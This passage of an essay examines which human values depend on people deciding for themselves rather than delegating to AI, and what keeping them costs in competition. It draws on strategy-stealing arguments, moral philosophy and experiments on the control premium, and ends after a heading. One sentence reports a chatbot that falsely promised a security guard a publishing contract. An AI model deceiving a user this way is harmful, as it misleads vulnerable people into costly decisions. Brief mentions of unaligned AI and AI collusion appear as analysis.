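# Human values that cannot be delegated to AI, and the competitive cost of keeping them

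## Delegation to AI and the argument that nothing need be lost

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person or organisation would otherwise make. People already do this with travel bookings and routine email. As the systems improve, delegated decisions tend to become quicker and cheaper than human ones, so anyone who competes for money, customers, votes or territory has a reason to delegate more. Some people would still rather settle certain matters themselves, take their time, or keep to rules that a purely ambitious competitor would drop. This raises the question of how much influence they lose by doing so, and whether they have to lose any.

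Suppose two family firms make kitchen cabinets in the same region. They have equal capital, equally good staff and the same AI system, which faithfully does whatever its owner wants. The owner of the first firm lets the AI run everything, including prices, suppliers, hiring, negotiations with the bank and investment of the profits, and she reads a summary four times a year. The two sisters who own the second firm use the AI for nearly all of the same work but make the important decisions themselves. They interview every recruit, talk for a fortnight before closing a workshop, and refuse to drop a supplier who stood by their father, although the AI has shown them what he costs. After twenty years, will the sisters own less than their neighbour?

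In economics, all three owners are principals, meaning people, groups or institutions on whose behalf someone else acts. The first owner is a full delegator, a principal who hands every decision to AI wherever this brings an advantage. The sisters are restrained principals, who keep people in some decisions or refuse some means, and may lose influence as a result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegating from merely splitting up work, because whoever delegates also transfers authority and responsibility. The sisters therefore keep more than a list of tasks. The paper also discusses the principal-agent problem, in which the agent has motives of its own and acts on them. The example of the cabinet firms deliberately leaves this problem out, so if the sisters fall behind, it will not be because any AI misbehaved.

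Many people would side with the sisters, at least when they face no competition themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, giving each of them one scenario from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional matters. Those who feared that automation would take away personal fulfilment wanted less automation, and in written answers people often favoured letting the AI do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. The scenarios were hypothetical, and none included a rival who had delegated more.

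### The strategy-stealing assumption

According to a well-known argument, the sisters could have everything the first owner has by doing as she does, and could then spend the proceeds on whatever they care about. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), gave the argument its usual form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). In his example, the rival is an unaligned AI, one with goals nobody intended, rather than a neighbour. The AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. Christiano asks whether humans can expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

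Jessica Taylor had already argued that they can, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Taylor describes a game in which each player picks an action and receives a share of a fixed prize, with shares that are never negative and always add up to one. An unknown fact about the world may affect the shares, but the game is symmetric. If two players trade places, their shares do too, so nobody has a built-in advantage. Taylor proves that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above one, then, given the other players' policies, it has a policy that brings it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

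In the proof for k = 100, the AI is one player in a hundred. The humans divide into 99 groups, each the size of the AI, and each group independently chooses its action using the AI's policy. The AI and the 99 groups are then interchangeable, so by symmetry each expects 1%, which gives the humans 99% in total. The humans need to know the AI's policy, but they don't need to know anything about the hidden fact.

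The theorem's guarantee applies to majorities. Taylor also constructs a game in which any majority that acts together can take almost the whole prize. Each player names one of many options, and the prize goes to those who named the most popular one. The majority agrees on an option at random, and outsiders can only guess which. So if most of the world delegates fully and acts as a bloc, the theorem gives a small group of restrained principals no guarantee, even if they later change their minds and start copying.

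Taylor admits a further gap between the game and the world. In the game everybody can choose from the same actions. Outside it, the step that gains resources depends on where one stands, and a cabinet maker cannot repeat the moves of a shipping line. What has to be copied is something like a way of turning one's own circumstances into resources, and Taylor leaves open how anyone would read such a thing off another agent's behaviour. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that this can nevertheless be done: for any strategy by which an unaligned AI could influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". (The name comes from the mathematics of games, where one player's supposed winning strategy turns out to be available to the other. Nobody robs anyone.)

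Flexible influence is money, power and other means whose use can be decided later. People need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal can put resources directly toward that goal. Humans who copied its plan exactly would use up their resources before deciding what they wanted, so they have to adapt the plan to gain flexible influence instead. This is often easy. For example, an AI that trades on behalf of a person can make the same trades as the unaligned AI and put the money into that person's account.

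Christiano's post drew a long argument in the comments, mainly with Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such proposals. Wei Dai thought "assumption" was the wrong word because people were treating the claim as a goal. Wei Dai argued that this makes sense only if the claim is not too hard to make true and its truth would get people most of what they want. Christiano answered that he had meant a premise for use in other arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the goal. Wei Dai also noticed that both of them kept switching between a narrow claim, that humans can gather a similar amount of flexible influence, and a broader one, which adds that having this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome.

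The sisters might reject either claim. They might object to the narrow claim by saying that they cannot keep up with their neighbour while refusing her methods. Or they might grant that they could keep up by adopting her methods, but reply that no amount of money will later buy them twenty years of having run their own firm.

### Labour, and the values that direct it

The argument's main strength is that it does not need people to be good workers. Labour can be separated from the values that direct it and from whatever those values are about. When a retired dentist pays a manager to look after her savings, the manager does the labour, her wishes direct it, and the purpose is her grandchildren's schooling. The three are more closely joined in a working cabinet maker, who does the labour himself, for his own reasons and largely for his own household. AI could separate them, with machines doing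 the labour while human values continued to direct it and people continued to enjoy the results.

On this view, human work could lose nearly all its market value without humans losing any influence. People would own capital, faithful AIs would manage it for them, and each owner would keep roughly the share she started with, provided she saved at the same rate as everyone else. The objection that humans cannot compete with machines would then fail, because AIs would do the competing on their behalf.

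Against this hope, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that individuals would still lose ground even if everyone had a loyal personal AI. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, government and culture, without any sudden takeover. Companies and states would have better AIs than individuals because they could spend more on computation, which buys more thinking. Someone who sues a large company today faces human opponents she may outwit, but she could not count on outwitting a far more powerful model. Corporate AIs could also share what they know and act as one, while millions of personal AIs with different aims would find it hard to combine. The essay's proposed remedy is something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, with personal AIs helping at the margin.

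It is hard to say how far to believe this argument, which has little data behind it. The author reports that a project to study bargaining between unequal AIs shrank to almost nothing for lack of funding. One reader objected that personal AIs with shared values would coordinate much better than human negotiators do. The essay is also mostly about principals who start out unequal, unlike the two cabinet firms. Another reader, whose comment is closer to the sisters' case, argued that less cautious people can let their AIs operate with less human oversight and will pull ahead for that reason.

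Separating values from labour works for the dentist because she does not care who picks her shares. It is difficult for the sisters because they value choosing their staff themselves, and choosing is also the kind of slow human labour that the argument proposes to replace. A machine that took over the choice in order to serve their values would remove one of the things they value.

### "Other preferences"

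Christiano saw this coming. His post lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and the sisters belong under the last, "Other preferences". (The other ten concern the difficulty of aligning AI, values that drift over time, institutions that are hard to align, the fragility of human bodies, the fragility of human minds, lopsided persuasion, bargaining by threat, recklessness, collusion among AIs, and odd effects of simulations.)

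Christiano begins with the simplest case, in which people spend some of their resources on things other than shaping the future. If the unaligned AI puts all of its 1% into shaping the future and humans put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano does not think this defeats the argument. He suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long run, and treating the AI's greater patience as a one-time advantage. Wei Dai found this "too glib", because if people would on reflection care far more about the long run than they do now, a single loss of that kind could still mean losing much of what the future might have held. Christiano replied that he does worry about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future, and in particular about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed a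 good idea at the time.

Two further cases fit this treatment less well. The first is that people may care how they acquire resources. The sisters will not drop their father's supplier, and a competitor without such scruples could pull ahead of them. Someone who spends resources has a smaller stake but can still invest it as well as anyone, whereas someone who refuses a method is at a disadvantage whenever that method would have worked best. Taylor's game leaves out such people, because its players care about their shares and not about how they get them. Christiano thinks strong preferences of this sort probably do break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to suppress the unscrupulous.

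In the second case, people are both the source of the values and the thing valued. Most people want to go on living, making choices and sometimes changing their minds, so an AI cannot protect what they value just by storing a fixed list of their wishes somewhere safe while it competes. The people themselves remain exposed to the competition, and they are easier to hurt, persuade and delay than any machine.

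Christiano thinks the effect is probably small, though he says he is not confident of this. That seems a fair guess for the question he was asking, because he was comparing humanity as a whole with an unaligned AI that starts from 1%, and most human decisions are more like booking a flight than running the family firm. But the sisters' neighbour is a human being who has the same software and fewer objections to relying on it. Whatever the sisters lose by holding back may well go to her, and Christiano's calculation would not count that loss, because the influence would still be in human hands. An effect that is small for humanity could therefore still put a particular firm out of business or end a particular way of life.

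A better AI does not obviously help either. Wei Dai asked Christiano what an AI should do when its user's wishes get in the way of winning, and saw a tension between respecting those wishes and staying competitive. Christiano answered that an AI should serve what the user would want on reflection, and that if a well-calibrated AI ever declined to defer to its user, we should expect it to be right on average. The sisters can agree with all of this, and they know that the AI is the better judge of recruits, but they still want to do the interviews themselves.

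People deciding what to delegate to AI have several questions to answer in order. The first is which of their values really depend on their own involvement, since much of what feels that way may turn out to be habit, or distrust that a better AI would cure. For the values that remain, they have to ask how much they would give up to keep them and which could wait until their resources are secure, given that slow deliberation puts them at a disadvantage while other people's AIs compete. They then have to estimate how much influence they would lose, for which there are rough formulas, and consider what kind of contest they are in, because a week's delay that means little to a cabinet maker can ruin a securities trader. It makes sense to choose a remedy only after answering these questions. They can delegate some decisions and keep others, withdraw from the contest under somebody's protection,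 or press for a rule that also binds their competitors, in which case they need a plan for a competitor who refuses to sign.

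## Telling apart values that can be delegated and values that cannot

The sisters who own the second cabinet firm make several decisions themselves instead of leaving them to their AI, and some of these choices may be due to habit or distrust. To find out whether they have another reason to conduct job interviews themselves, they can imagine that the AI hires exactly the people they would have hired, that the workshop does equally well and that the staff are just as content. Then they can ask whether they have lost anything they care about.

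The substitution test keeps the result fixed, changes only who decided or how the result came about, and checks whether anything of value is lost. If nothing is lost, a good enough AI can take over the decision without loss. If something is lost, the value is process-dependent, meaning that it depends on how the result comes about or who brings it about, and not only on the result.

Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may care about the process of choice, including who chooses, and still maximise consistently. Economists usually model people as choosing among results, which can make a preference about who chooses look confused. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is what a person ends up with, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how she came to have it. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the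 host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she takes a harder one when left to choose for herself.

Sen's distinction makes the test exact. Let x be the result, h its history (who chose, from which options and by what means), and v(x, h) the value of the two together. The test compares v when the person decides with v when the AI decides, for the same x. If the values are equal, she can delegate freely. If v is larger when she decides, she has a process-dependent value. But v can also be smaller when she decides. Sen's guest gains when somebody else picks her chair, and many managers would be glad to let a machine decide who works over Christmas.

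The test is easy to run badly. If the sisters picture the AI hiring somebody dreadful, they have changed the result as well as the chooser, and they learn only that they distrust the AI. They may also want to keep the hiring because they are used to doing it. To check for this, they can imagine that the AI had always done the hiring, and done it well, and ask whether they would take over the job knowing that the results would be no better. If they would, habit cannot be the whole explanation.

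### Four cases

Tax returns are among the easiest cases. If software files the same figures that the taxpayer would have reached herself, she saves the time she would have spent on them. The test gives the same result in reverse, since hardly anyone whose software already does the sums would ask to do them again. But she may still care how the software arrives at her tax bill. If an ordinary deduction and a legal scheme that she considers shabby would lead to the same bill, she may well prefer the deduction. She can delegate the arithmetic and still tell the software which routes to avoid.

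If an AI wrote a best man's wedding speech word for word as he would have written it after three bad drafts, and nobody ever found out, many people would still think something had gone wrong. The groom takes the speech as a sign, among other things, that his friend sat down and thought about him, and in this case the friend did not. The best man could have let the AI check the dates or warn him that he was running long, much as best men have always borrowed jokes, but he had to think about his friend himself.

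At least the drafting of a constitution can be delegated, since few citizens write any part of theirs. Officers on General MacArthur's staff wrote the draft of Japan's present constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese parliament then debated, amended and adopted it. Japanese conservatives have complained ever since that foreigners wrote it, but many of them also dislike its contents, above all the clause renouncing war, so their complaint is not purely about authorship. A hypothetical case separates authorship from content. Suppose an AI can predict the result of a referendum perfectly, and the government brings the text into force without a vote. The text and the majority supporting it are the same as they would have been with a vote, but the citizens have not adopted anything. They could reasonably object that they had not governed themselves, even though they had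 been governed well.

Raising a child is the hardest of the four because it is difficult to say what holding the result fixed would mean. A machine nurse might bring up a child to be exactly as healthy, kind and capable as the parents would have. But parents also want the child to know them and to have been looked after by them, so nobody else can produce the full result they want. They can still delegate parts of the job. Parents can hand over the laundry and the night-time temperature checks without regret, and they may hand over the maths homework too, but few would delegate the choice of a school or the bedtime story. Where they draw the line depends a good deal on custom. For centuries, rich families left most of the daily work to nurses, governesses and boarding schools, though they generally kept the large decisions for themselves.

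### Deciding, doing and refusing

Citizens who want their referendum care about making the decision themselves. The best man, if he has a conscience about the speech, cares about doing it himself. The taxpayer who avoids the shabby scheme refuses to use certain means. These values differ most in what the people who hold them would accept as a substitute.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* gives the standard modern account of why deciding matters. Raz holds that an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life, which she shapes through successive decisions. This requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He gives two examples of people without adequate options. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can decide only when to eat and when to scratch himself. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal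 that hunts her, and she can think only about escape. Raz says neither is autonomous, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all about survival.

Raz's autonomous person is only part author of her life, so someone who cares about deciding can still delegate a great deal. She can accept research, drafts, forecasts and warnings, and give standing instructions for matters that bore her, but she won't accept a better decision in place of her own. The sisters could also end up like the woman on the island. If competition becomes so fierce that every choice but one would ruin the firm, they may still make all the decisions but lose most of what they valued in making them.

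The main philosophical accounts of the value of doing concern achievement. Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* starts from golf, where the player wants the ball in the hole but refuses to carry it there, because the point is to get it there by a difficult route. Hurka thinks that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about its product. People who care about achievement can accept tools as long as the difficulty remains, and they can often exchange one achievement for another. A climber whose mountain is closed will find another, but she won't take a helicopter to the summit because that would remove the difficulty.

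Difficulty explains less of why a father can't delegate the bedtime story. Even if he finds reading it easy, he still has to do it himself, because his child wants him as well as the story. Another demanding activity can't replace it. The best he can do is read a shorter story or read tomorrow instead.

The best-known defence of refusing is Bernard Williams's, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his debate with J. J. C. Smart. Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research much harder. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, has an obvious reason to tell George to accept. Williams replies that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, and that asking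 George to set aside the convictions he most identifies with whenever the overall effect on welfare favours it attacks his integrity. Williams did not think refusing is always right. In his other example, a visitor can save nineteen captives by shooting one, and Williams suspects that he should.

People like George can delegate almost everything, so long as the AI refuses what they refuse. In the history h, they care which means were used and hardly at all who chose them. But having the AI do the forbidden thing for them is no better than doing it themselves. If the sisters' AI drops their father's supplier without consulting them, they have still dropped him. A better result doesn't make up for it, though competition makes it possible to argue every day that "someone worse will do it anyway".

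### The case that involvement matters only for its effects

*Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2003) defends the view that enjoyable experience is the only thing good for a person and painful experience the only thing bad for her. On this view the sisters are using the wrong test. They should keep the interviews if they enjoy them or would be miserable without them, and otherwise let them go. Crisp says that this is a theory of what is good for individuals, and that there may be other values, such as moral ones, so it largely leaves George's refusal unchallenged. It does challenge the idea that deciding and doing things are good in themselves for the people who do them.

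The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not only to experience doing them. Theunissen makes the same distinction in reply to philosophers who blur it, and adds that much depends on the activity and on what counts as success in it. Nozick also imagined a result machine, less famous but closer to AI, which produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced. He was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us.

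Crisp compares P, who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, chooses her own path and enjoys it all, with Q, who has spent her whole life in a machine with exactly the same experiences. Hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them. Crisp grants that the example is powerful and that most of us will recoil from this conclusion, but he tries to explain that reaction away. He argues that valuing accomplishment and autonomy for their own sake is a useful rule of thumb. Writing novels and governing oneself are usually enjoyable, so people who value them this way tend to end up happier than people who chase enjoyment directly. The origin of these values may also be a reason to distrust them. Hunters who brought home more meat probably won esteem for it, and we may have inherited both that esteem and a taste for accomplishment.

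These explanations are somewhat persuasive, and more so in a world of capable AI, because a rule of thumb can stop being useful when the conditions that produced it change. If people valued self-reliance because those who relied on others went hungry, they could reasonably drop it once a machine reliably fed them. But explaining where a value came from does not show that it is unfounded, and Crisp admits that pleasure has an evolutionary explanation too. He thinks the case for pleasure is stronger because every culture has sought it, while individual accomplishment matters more in some places than in others. That is a reason not to treat the sisters' preferences as universal, but a much weaker reason to think the sisters are mistaken.

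Crisp also argues that consequentialists, who hold that only what happens matters morally, should be wary of caring who brings something about. Sen had already shown a way round this by counting facts such as "the sisters chose their staff" as part of what happens. *Achievement, welfare and consequentialism*, a 2001 reply to an earlier paper by Crisp, likewise denies that counting achievement as part of well-being gradually leads to giving up consequentialism.

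Crisp's example of R is harder to answer. R does everything that P does but enjoys none of it. Crisp doubts that this life has any value for her, and many readers will agree. One could reply that a person's good may require both achievement and enjoyment, as a fire needs both fuel and air. Crisp rejects this because he sees no reason why achievement could not add something alone if it can add something alongside enjoyment. But it is not clear why achievement must add something alone, since things often contribute only in combination. The example may show that self-government without enjoyment is worth little to anyone, which should worry the sisters if they have come to dread the interviews, but it does not show that enjoyment is enough.

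Another reply is that people's refusal to plug in may not be good evidence of anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a study by Weijers rejected Nozick's offer, but about a third of these had ignored its terms, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine that their life so far had been a simulation and that they could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when told nothing about it, 13% when told that their real self was in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told that their real self was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people mainly want to keep the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he maintains the argument and adds risk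 aversion as a further cause.

The bias is probably real, and it is the reason for running the substitution test backwards, but it doesn't explain everything. We would expect far fewer than half of people to leave a familiar life for an unknown one if they cared only about what they were used to, and nearly all to leave if they cared only about reality. The 13% figure is often given as the result of the whole experiment, as it is in the encyclopedia, but it comes from the prison version, and a prisoner gets to decide and do very little. De Brigard's students would also have had to leave behind everyone they thought they knew.

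Later experiments have not settled the question. Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. Rowland asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90% chose the real one, but Rowland did not let them answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would have. Even a convinced hedonist has a reason to choose the real life when both are equally pleasant, because she might be wrong about hedonism and gives up no pleasure by choosing it.

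The substitution test, too, can show that a value exists but not how much it matters to people. Because the test keeps the result fixed, people give up nothing by choosing involvement, so even the slightest preference for it will show up. To learn how much the value matters, one has to see what people give up for it.

Desire theory is a more complicated case than hedonism. It holds that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. If she only has to believe she has got it, a convincing illusion would do. On the more common version, she must actually get it, so a woman who wants to choose her own staff loses something whenever a machine chooses them, however good it is. But if AI assistance gradually made people stop wanting to decide anything, a desire theorist would find it hard to say what they had lost. Crisp accepts a conclusion of this kind. He imagines an angel who offers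 you the very long life of an oyster and will alter your desires so that you want it intensely, and he thinks the hedonist must agree that this life would then be better for you. Anyone reluctant to accept the angel's offer will want to know how an AI's users came to have their preferences before concluding that the AI has satisfied them.

### Achievement when machines do the work

In November 2019 Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time Go world champion, retired. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten him 4–1 three years earlier, and he said that even as number one he would not be at the top. Crisp had already raised a similar doubt, asking whether physics at Einstein's level would seem so valuable if we were all about as clever as Einstein.

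Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that the loss extends well beyond champions. They judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, how far it resulted from the person's own actions rather than luck, what she put into it, and whether she acted voluntarily. Effort usually counts, but they do not require it, since an opera that came easily to Mozart is no less an achievement. On this account, automation can take most of the achievement out of a job without eliminating the job. Workers who maintain the machines are like a band's road crew, who are necessary to the concert but do not perform it. Warehouse pickers who follow a route planned by an algorithm no longer do the part of the work that called for judgement.

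People who direct the machines fare best in this account, though Danaher and Nyholm doubt that even they escape. AlphaGo's designers built a program whose best moves surprised them, so they can take credit for the program but hardly for the moves. The sisters' neighbour has a weaker claim to credit than the designers, because she did not build her AI and reads its summary only four times a year. Her firm's success is hers in the sense that she owns the firm and once made a sensible choice.

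*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, grants that automation threatens meaningful work but finds the achievement gap much less worrying because the idea is ambiguous. Some achievements could disappear without leaving fewer overall. A robot that put a golf ball in the hole every time would take nothing from golfers, because nobody needs the ball to be there. Machines threaten achievements that meet other people's needs, such as making a good cabinet at a fair price. A former cabinet maker can still make cabinets for pleasure, but if he valued being useful, the hobby will not replace that.

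Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes the extreme case, a "solved world" in which machines do everything people need better than people can. Even leisure might lose much of its point there, since a pill could replace exercise. Bostrom thinks people could still set themselves artificial purposes, goals that only their own efforts can meet, as they do in games. He also expects some purposes to survive because other people want a particular person to act. Better machine writing would not make the best man redundant at a wedding, for example, because the groom wanted a speech from him rather than the best one available. People in Bostrom's solved world, however, face no competition. The sisters can adopt artificial purposes in their free time, but at work they still compete with the neighbour for the same cabinet customers.

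### An AI that knows what its owner wants to keep

If the sisters' AI understood all of this about them, it could run the payroll, order the timber and draw up a list of applicants, but leave the interviews to them. Dividing the work this way is right for many process-dependent values, and many of the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed wanted something like it.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the common practice of treating human values as a numerical reward that a machine can infer from people's choices. In the usual model, the probability that someone picks an option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is how much she can expect to value it and β is how reliably she picks what she prefers. In Sen's garden party example, a machine that counts only chairs as outcomes would see the guest take the hard chair ten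 times, infer that she likes hard chairs, and lead her to one, although she would rather be led to a comfortable one.

The remedy is to include the history in what the machine learns, and formal methods exist for this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual reward functions cannot express preferences that extend over time, and suggest richer ones that can. They also argue that people work out many of their preferences from reasons as they go, and may have no single scale for weighing them. They therefore think an AI should aim to be a good assistant rather than to maximise its user's preferences. For example, a good secretary learns which letters her employer always answers himself without giving them a numerical score.

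A harder question is whether a decision that the AI hands back is still the person's own. The preprint *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's word "opting" for large, often irreversible choices that a person makes while aware of the life she is giving up. The opposite is drifting, where inertia or procedure determines her future. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. A system ranks careers and describes one as realistic, and the user who accepts it appears to have chosen it. In one of Ji's examples, a security guard in Guangdong spent months discussing his poems with a chatbot that promised him a publishing contract. He went to the place it named for the signing, and nobody came. Such cases illustrate the argument but do not show how common the problem is. The argument also applies to the sisters.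 If the AI sends them three candidates out of two hundred, ranked by merit, and they always hire the top one, the AI is deciding whom to hire even though they hold the interviews.

They could ask for all two hundred applications, or for three chosen at random from the qualified ones, or for the AI to withhold its ranking until they have made up their minds. Each option gives them more of the decision but also lets them choose worse than the AI would have. If the AI returned only the decisions they were certain to get right, it would still be controlling the outcome. So it has to let them make mistakes it could have prevented, which breaks the substitution test's assumption that the result stays the same. Even when they make the same choice as the AI, they need time to read the applications and meet the candidates. The neighbour's AI can skip these steps and may already have hired the best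 candidates.

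## Measuring what people will pay to decide for themselves

How much the sisters lose by interviewing their own recruits depends partly on how badly they want to do it. If they would stop once the AI's recruits proved noticeably better, their neighbour could never gain much from their reluctance to delegate, but she could gain a great deal if they kept interviewing even as their orders ran out. Economists measure this kind of preference with the control premium, which is the expected money a person gives up to make a decision herself, or to have her earnings depend on her own performance instead of someone else's.

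The measurement is harder than it sounds, because people also keep decisions for reasons that have nothing to do with liking control. Let p be the chance that the elder sister gives herself of picking a good recruit, q the chance she gives the AI, and c what choosing is worth to her, expressed in the same units. She keeps the decision whenever

p + c > q.

An observer who sees only that she kept it can't tell why. Perhaps c is large, or she distrusts the AI and q is too low, or she is overconfident and p is too high. A record of how the AI's past recruits turned out would correct q, and a record of her own would correct p. Neither record would change c, the only one of the three that reflects a process-dependent value.

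### Betting on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) dealt with the problem by asking for people's beliefs first. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, looked at each of a set of logic puzzles for fifteen seconds. Half the puzzles came from a quiz they would take themselves, and half from a quiz a partner would take. They estimated the chance that each puzzle would be answered correctly, and were paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates. They learned only afterwards that they would also choose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair paid $20 if they got a particular puzzle right, and the other paid $20 if their partner got a different one right.

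Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of their choices. If they had cared only about money, they would have done so in 56.4%, given their stated beliefs, and in 50% if their beliefs had been accurate. The difference between 50% and 56.4% is overconfidence, and the rest, which beliefs cannot explain, is the control premium. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the bets' expected earnings.

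Individual participants differed widely from the average, according to the working paper that preceded the article (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012). Of the 84 participants whose individual choices it analysed, 69 behaved as if they had a fixed price, betting on themselves until the expected loss passed a certain level. By the strictest calculation, 45 of the 69 would pay nothing to bet on themselves, six would pay to have their money depend on the partner, and the other 18 gave up about $3 on average, when a typical bet was worth about $8. Hardly anyone bet on themselves when they thought the partner's chances were better by more than 20 percentage points.

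The working paper also found that people paid less for control when they could see its price. Those who had their own estimates on the screen bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, compared with the 56.3% they would have made by following the estimates. A smaller group, who looked at the puzzles but never estimated anything, bet on themselves in 64.9%. Owens and colleagues considered whether people were avoiding unfamiliar odds, since they know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's. Telling participants more about the partner did not lower the average individual's premium. But the overall gap almost vanished in the best-informed group, where a few people kept betting on the partner. That group had only 26 people, so the question is still open.

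Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, avoided having to measure beliefs by using probabilities that every player knew. Students in Zurich played in pairs. One of them, the principal, began with the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. Effort cost money but raised the chance of success by a known amount. She could pass the right to decide to the other player, who stood to gain more from a different project. She had to state the minimum effort she would require from him before delegating, and at that level she should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating.

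Her answers defined two lotteries. One had the chances and prizes she faced if she decided, and the other had those she faced if the other player took over and made exactly the minimum effort. Later she saw both lotteries with no decision attached and named the sure sum each was worth to her. Someone who cared only about money would have valued them equally. The large majority valued the delegation lottery more highly, by about 17% on average, so they had been willing to delegate only if it paid them better than deciding. The difference measures how much they valued the right to decide.

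Overconfidence and distrust can explain little of the result in this design because participants are told the chances, and attitudes to risk affect both lotteries. But a participant who carelessly demanded too much of her partner would still appear to value control. The principal also decided for another person, so she may have enjoyed the power. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, 2024) tested this in France and Japan with treatments that separated the desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. This seems to fit the sisters, who want to run their own firm and have no particular wish to order anyone about.

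### When the alternative is a machine

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms them. In a later experiment, participants accepted an algorithm's much better forecasts if they could adjust them slightly. *Don't patronize me!* cites this as evidence that people want their results to be their own. For some years researchers mostly interpreted such findings as distrust of machines, but people who wanted some say in the result would behave in much the same way.

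More recent experiments give less support to the idea that people particularly dislike delegating to machines. Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, found that clients would rather hand their investments to an algorithm than to a finance professional. Schaap ran three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic decisions and found little sign that participants avoided algorithms by default. They weighed how much control they kept against how much they stood to gain, and did so differently for the two kinds of decision.

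In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) had the same participants decide how far to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human, in a hiring task and a forecasting task. Participants delegated too little to both, even when told that both performed better, and they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If distrust of machines were the main obstacle, they should have preferred the human. The results are therefore good evidence that reluctance to give up the decision, rather than suspicion of the AI, explains much of the under-delegation. They are weaker evidence against overconfidence, since people who hear that an agent does better on average may think they are exceptions.

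A second design by the same researchers measures an amount instead of recording a yes or no. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, they offered people a menu of different payments for ceding control to an algorithm, and each person's answers showed the lowest payment they would accept. Telling people about the algorithm's accuracy made them more willing to use it, but they still used it too little.

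Other experiments do not separate the motives. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with help from an AI that could advise them, coach them or negotiate in their place. The paper reports that 44% preferred the adviser, although they would have earned more by letting the AI negotiate for them. One participant wrote "I still have full control", and another "I don't trust AI bots". The first sounds like c and the second like a low q. Participants were deliberately not told how well the AI negotiated, so even those with no wish for control had reason to hesitate before delegating.

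*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who thought the AI more accurate were much likelier to delegate grammar, travel and image questions to it. Evidence of its accuracy moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, prescribes. People can also be wrong about their own abilities. *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence* describes an image-classification task in which people could have done better than the AI alone by passing it the right images. The paper attributes their failure to misjudging which images were hard for them, even when they tried to delegate well, and someone who loses money through such a mistake gets nothing in return.

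To measure c for delegation to AI, an experimenter would want to combine several of these methods: first pay people to estimate their own and the AI's performance, then offer a human delegate for comparison, and then vary the payment for letting the AI decide. A survey of hypothetical choices can do a little of this statistically. Wheeler and colleagues found that fear of lost fulfilment was linked to a weaker wish for automation even after they allowed for trust in the AI, whereas worry about privacy made no separate difference.

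### Stakes, conscience and experience

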